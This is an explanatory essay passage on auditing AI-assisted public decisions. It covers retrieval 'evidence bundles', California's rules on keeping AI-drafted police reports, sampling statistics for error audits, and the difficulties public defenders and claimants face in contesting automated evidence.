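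On average, about a sixth of the relevant passages were missing from the top fifteen. Some omissions were unavoidable because some questions had more than fifteen relevant passages. The figures exclude four questions that the supplier's content filter blocked, and counting those as failures lowers recall to 82.1%. None of these numbers measures whether the answers were right. A model that checks its own statements may repeat the same misreading.

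Gaikwad's team also watched 24 people aged 18 to 24 use the system to understand two bills on AI. Participants could check the source of every answer with one click, but seldom did. One praised the citations as a way to "cross-check and cross-verify the sources", then added, "I have not checked the sources here." Several saw the mere presence of citations as a reason to trust the answer.

This may have been sensible in a short, unpaid session with nothing at stake. The researchers did not plant errors, so the study did not measure how many the participants would have missed. But it shows that a log of displayed citations is not evidence that anybody read them. Gaikwad and colleagues suggest showing the relevant words of the bill next to every statement, and having people confirm an important clause before they propose changes. The inspector could then see the daughter's own sentence about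 the nurse next to the claim that a double dose was given.

The participants were good at finding gaps in the bills themselves. A question suggested by the system led one participant to the text of a bill, where they noticed that it set a 60-day limit on keeping data but did not require anyone to delete the data afterwards. The study did not cover the functions for rewriting a bill and publishing the proposal. The system's nine listed operations also do not include marking a citation as wrong, or removing a passage and asking again.

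### A record of what the system left out

A reader who opened every citation in AI-Voyager would learn nothing about the passages its search had missed. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) proposes a form of negative provenance to fill this gap. Niu compares search software with the palace officials who carried reports to the emperor in Tang dynasty China. These officials could keep a famine from influencing a decision without falsifying anything, by delivering the report too late.

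Under the proposal, the system attaches an *evidence bundle* to each important output. The bundle lists the model's context (the text it receives before it answers), the candidates the search retrieved but excluded, and the passages the software cut off for lack of space. For each excluded item, it gives a short description, the scores and a standard code for the reason. The organisation also saves the query, the thresholds and the version of the document collection.

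Suppose the care regulator switches to a tool that retrieves passages instead of whole documents. It retrieves 40 passages about the company and gives eight of them to the model. The bundle might look like this:

| What happened | Passages | What the inspector sees first |
|---|---|---|
| Used | 8 | Full text, beside the sentences that cite it |
| Excluded as a duplicate | 14 | Source, date and the passage it supposedly repeats |
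| Excluded as over three years old | 9 | Source and date |
| Excluded as about another company | 6 | Source and the company's name |
| Cut off for length | 3 | Source, date and length |

The pharmacy audit is one of the last three. The company would recognise it immediately. The inspector may not realise why it matters, but a line reading "pharmacy audit, cut off for length" gives her a reason to open it.

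Overseers need to check the codes too, because the software assigns them. In the invented asylum case, the woman's explanation on page 31 mentions the police and March, as page 12 does, so a program could easily have coded it as a duplicate even though it contained the one fact that reconciled her two accounts. An overseer should therefore open a few items coded as duplicates as well as the items that look important.

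Bundles are more informative when someone compares many of them. Suppose ten of the 40 passages come from the company or its suppliers, and none of those ten is among the eight used. If a passage's origin made no difference to whether it was used, the chance of this would be C(30, 8)/C(40, 8), or about 7.6%, so it could easily happen once. The chance of it happening in three separate files with the same numbers would be about one in 2,300. If it did, the regulator would have to explain why its tool rarely passes on the other side's evidence. There might be a good reason, such as companies' replies being mostly form letters, but an inspector who had only one file would not have known to ask.

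A bundle covers only the 40 passages that the search retrieved, so it omits anything ranked 41st or lower and anything that nobody loaded into the system. The overseer still needs to search occasionally by another method, such as plain keywords.

Storing the passages costs very little. At 2,000 characters each, all 40 take up about 80 kilobytes, so an ordinary memory stick could hold 100,000 such bundles. The labor of building the feature and reading its output costs much more.

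Privacy is a more serious difficulty, because the excluded passages may describe residents of other homes who have nothing to do with the case. A public body should not keep extra copies of their medical details for years in case someone needs them. The bundle can instead hold a reference to each passage and a *hash*, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters the text. The regulator then has to keep the original documents for as long as somebody can challenge the decision, or the references will point to documents that no longer exist.

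Secrecy is easier to handle because the company and the overseer don't need the same evidence bundle. The company could get the dates, document types and exclusion codes, while an inspector or court could read the passages. Even a description can identify a complainant in a small home, so someone would have to review the material before releasing it. Suppliers may object that thresholds and rankings are trade secrets, but Niu points out that such a record doesn't require access to the model's internals. The proposal is untested, and nobody has measured whether reviewers find more omissions with evidence bundles than without them.

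### Drafts of police reports

Records can also be missing because a supplier chose not to keep them. Draft One, made by the police-equipment company Axon, turns body-camera audio into a draft report, which the officer edits. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, investigated it in July 2025, the officer copied the text into the police report, and the original draft vanished when the window closed. Axon described this as "by design".

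After that, nobody could tell which words came from the software. EFF gives the example of a suspect who says "yeah" throughout a conversation to show that he is listening. If the report presents this as agreement, a defence lawyer needs to know whether the officer understood it that way or merely failed to correct the software. The only evidence would be the officer's memory. Officers could also generate several drafts from one recording, and no record would show whether they differed. Axon promoted its audit log as a safeguard, but EFF obtained examples and found that they showed little about how officers had used the tool.

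California responded with SB 524, which the state's public defenders' association sponsored and which took effect in January 2026. Penal Code section 13663 now requires each police agency to have a policy under which AI-assisted reports name the program used and prominently state that AI wrote them fully or in part. The officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the official report, along with an audit trail that shows who used the AI and with which recordings.

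A defence lawyer who obtains both versions can compare them word by word. If the first draft turned "yeah" into "he admitted" and the officer didn't correct it, the lawyer can ask about that wording in cross-examination.

An earlier version of the California bill would have made agencies keep every draft, but the final law only requires them to keep the first. An officer who generates three drafts and uses the third can therefore lawfully discard the two later ones. The law also doesn't require the agency to record the model's version, its settings or the instructions it received. The California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025), an analysis of the final bill, notes that amendments narrowed the audit trail.

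The law also applies only to software that drafts reports from recordings or from an officer's dictation. It apparently wouldn't cover a Copilot search like the one behind the West Midlands football report, even though a police force was using AI there to write about the public. Even when drafts are kept, California exempts police narratives from public disclosure, as EFF points out, so researchers looking for a pattern across thousands of reports may have less access than the lawyer in a single case.

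Axon has changed its product since the investigation. Its *Draft One User Guide* (2026) lists an "Original AI-generated draft retention report", which suggests that agencies can now keep the drafts. The absence of drafts in 2025 was therefore a design choice rather than a technical necessity.

### What a sample can find

Good records let an auditor check outputs long after the event, but few organisations can afford to check them all. How many checks are enough depends on what the auditor wants to know. If a share *p* of the outputs is faulty and the auditor picks *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is

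1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 9% of outputs contain faults, an auditor who checks 32 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding none would therefore be fairly good evidence that the fault rate is below 9%, but not that it is near zero. To rule out a rate above 1% with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 300 checks with no faults. As a rule of thumb, *n* checks with no faults rule out rates above roughly 3/*n*.

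The size of the collection hardly affects these figures. Three hundred random checks estimate the error rate for a million summaries almost as precisely as for 10,000. An organisation can therefore get a good estimate from few checks, but those checks protect few people because most summaries remain unchecked.

Suppose a department produces 10,000 summaries, of which 900 are faulty, and checks 0.3% of them, close to the estimated checking rate for the Home Office's asylum summaries. Those 30 checks have a 94% chance of finding at least one fault, and on average they find about three. The other 897 or so faulty summaries go to officials unchecked, because each had only a 0.3% chance of being selected. Even if the department knows accurately that 9% of its summaries are wrong, that doesn't help a claimant whose summary is among them unless the department acts to lower the rate or lets her see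 her own summary.

The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. Beck and colleagues' participants caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. An auditor who did no better would need 106 checks instead of 32 for a 95% chance of catching a fault. If the same auditor found no faults in 300 checks, that would rule out only fault rates above about 3.2%. The organisation can measure how often an auditor misses faults by mixing summaries with known faults into the sample.

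Random samples also contain few unusual cases. If 2% of applicants needed an interpreter for a rare language, 300 random checks would include about six of them, too few for an auditor to notice that the tool fails them twice as often as others. Auditors should therefore draw extra cases from groups where errors are likely or especially harmful, and keep a separate random sample for estimating the overall error rate. An audit that finds no problems is no longer valid once the supplier changes the model.

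Organisations could instead check every output that is about to harm someone. If the department refuses 3,000 of the 10,000 claimants, checking their summaries before the refusals go out would take 100 times as many checks as its sample of 30. This would be expensive, but it would focus the checks on the cases where a mistake does most damage. Showing those claimants their own summaries would cost less.

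A low number of complaints is a poor substitute for such checks. Niu found that countries with more digitised public administration were less likely to have any publicly recorded AI incident, and suggests that capable bureaucracies may absorb failures without anyone outside noticing. The statistical evidence is thin, because the significant result comes from a robustness check that rests on six countries, and the other models show the same pattern less precisely. Niu also accepts that the more digitised administrations may simply be safer. A lack of recorded incidents is consistent with either explanation, which is a reason to look for errors instead of waiting for reports.

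### Time, expertise and someone who has to answer

People who receive the right records may still be unable to use them. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 American public defenders and people who work with them about software used against their clients, such as facial recognition and programs that interpret mixed DNA samples. They struggled to challenge this evidence, even though challenging evidence is their job and they have courts, disclosure rules and years of practice to help them.

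Some defendants did not learn that the police had used the software at all. Others were told that a facial-recognition match was only an "investigative" lead. The police would put the matched photograph in a line-up, a witness would pick it out, and the prosecution would rely on the witness. Lawyers could not ask for a hearing on the software's reliability because the match was not evidence. The Home Office makes a similar argument when it calls its asylum summaries an additional aid. In both cases, the tool influences what a person considers next, but officials describe its role in a way that keeps it from being challenged.

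Records were often missing. One defender explained that the police only had to keep a screenshot of the first eight of the around 200 results the system returned. If the defendant came up third and a man with a history of similar crimes came up ninth, the defendant's lawyer would never find out about the other man. Niu's evidence bundle would have kept all the results.

When records did exist, companies claimed trade secrecy, or the documents arrived just before trial while the client waited in jail. Independent experts were scarce, and many people with the right knowledge worked for the software companies or the government. Some defence offices had their own experts, and one lawyer called the difference "night and day", but most offices could not afford them.

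If a system has a "remove this source and rerun" button, challengers need to be able to use it without the other side watching. Defenders sometimes wanted a laboratory to rerun its DNA software on a different assumption, for example that the defendant's brother had contributed to the sample. Several believed that laboratories would tell the prosecutor about such requests and so reveal the defence's strategy. If the care regulator's system logs every test that the company runs, the inspector handling the case should not have access to that log.

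When defenders came close to a real test of the software, prosecutors sometimes withdrew the evidence or offered an attractive plea deal. The client benefited, but nobody found out whether the software worked, and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again. An overseer with a duty to investigate the tool itself could continue after a case settled. These accounts come from one side, since Jin and Salehi did not interview prosecutors, judges or laboratories. Practice also varies across the country.

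Many of the same problems came up at a January 2024 workshop of American officials, technology companies, researchers and lawyers for people affected by automated decisions. According to *Challenging the Machine*, the workshop organisers' account in Lawfare, a woman with severe physical disabilities described how hard it was to challenge decisions by Idaho's Medicaid agency, which pays for care, after it adopted an automated assessment of need.

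*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 recommendations drawn from the discussion. It recommends that agencies tell people when a decision rests partly on an automated process, test the means of challenge on real examples before launch, and stop suppliers from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. It also recommends an exit plan, so that an agency can abandon a system if it turns out that people can't challenge it, however much the agency has spent.

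Their recommendation on legal criteria addresses the core of the care company's problem. If the legal test is whether a treatment is a "medical necessity", a claimant must be able to raise relevant facts that the automated process never considered, not just correct its existing inputs. Likewise, the company needs a right to submit the pharmacy audit even if the software has no category for it.

Landau and colleagues also recommend that a system be able to reproduce a decision exactly when someone challenges it. This is reasonable for software with fixed rules but difficult for a language model, particularly one that a supplier runs and may withdraw. An agency that can't guarantee exact reproduction should save the original output with its evidence bundle and treat any rerun as a new test. If ten reruns produce three different conclusions, the agency should tell the claimant, because the variation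 is a ground for challenge.

Explanations can annoy people who have no power to change the result. In *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink (2024) studied a screen that explained to drivers in Amsterdam why a public charging point was charging their electric cars at a certain speed. The experts behind the project expected drivers to use the information to judge whether the system was fair. The drivers mostly found the explanations a burden and asked what use the information was if they could not override the system. Little was at stake for them. A refused claimant would probably be more interested in an explanation, but she would also have even more reason to want a remedy.

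Alfrink reviewed 19 publications and derived a framework of five system features and six organisational practices. The features are safeguards against harmful behaviour, controls that let people correct a decision, explanations, a way to request human review, and tools for outside scrutiny. The practices range from assessing harm before development to oversight by third parties. Alfrink summarises what other writers recommend and does not measure what works. The framework's most useful requirement is that reviewers must have the authority to change a decision and be able to use more information than the AI gave them, since a reviewer who sees only the AI's summary can do little except agree with it.

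Amsterdam's parking enforcement uses several of these features. Cars with cameras read number plates and check whether the driver has paid. After the system went live, the city realised that some drivers had a good excuse, such as stopping briefly to unload. It added a human check of the photographs before any fine, and a website where drivers can see the pictures of their own car and object, pointing out anything the camera may have missed.

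The website would achieve nothing if the city could dismiss drivers' submissions as freely as DOGE dismissed Michael McDonald's objections to cancelling humanities grants. The care regulator could avoid this problem by requiring the inspector to answer each disputed link in writing before she signs, and by barring her from relying on any she has not answered. The company would then get either a correction or a written reason it could challenge in court.

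### When there is too much to read

All of this gives overseers more to read, and they are already short of time. Jin and Salehi cite a report that public defenders in New Orleans once had about seven minutes per client for minor offences. Forty passages and a list of settings would not help a lawyer with so little time. *PaperTrail* warns that rich explanations often add mental effort without giving readers a practical way to check the evidence.

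The objection is a sound reason not to show everybody everything, but a much weaker reason not to keep records, because a stored bundle takes up no one's attention until somebody opens it. The inspector could start with the eight passages that the model used, then read a one-line description of each of the other 32 and open three of them. At a minute per passage and five seconds per description, this would take about 14 minutes, compared with 40 minutes to read all 40 passages. If nobody disputes the finding, the remaining passages can stay unread.

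Niu suggests deliberate delays for high-risk decisions, during which the official must ask for more evidence or record a reason for approval. In an earlier experiment that Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, making people think before they accepted an AI's advice reduced their reliance on wrong answers, but also on right ones. The regulator should reserve such delays for decisions that would do serious harm if wrong, and ask the inspector for a reason whether she accepts or rejects a doubtful link.

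Challengers can cause overload too. Landau and colleagues mention the risk that AI programs will flood agencies with comments, and a company could also have a model write an objection to each of the 32 unused passages. The regulator can ask challengers to name a link or an omitted document in each objection and explain briefly what is wrong, and it can answer identical objections together. It should look into an objection without first requiring proof that the error would have changed the outcome. The company can point to the pharmacy audit on the first day, for example, but only someone with access to the complaints can tell how many of them the audit explains.
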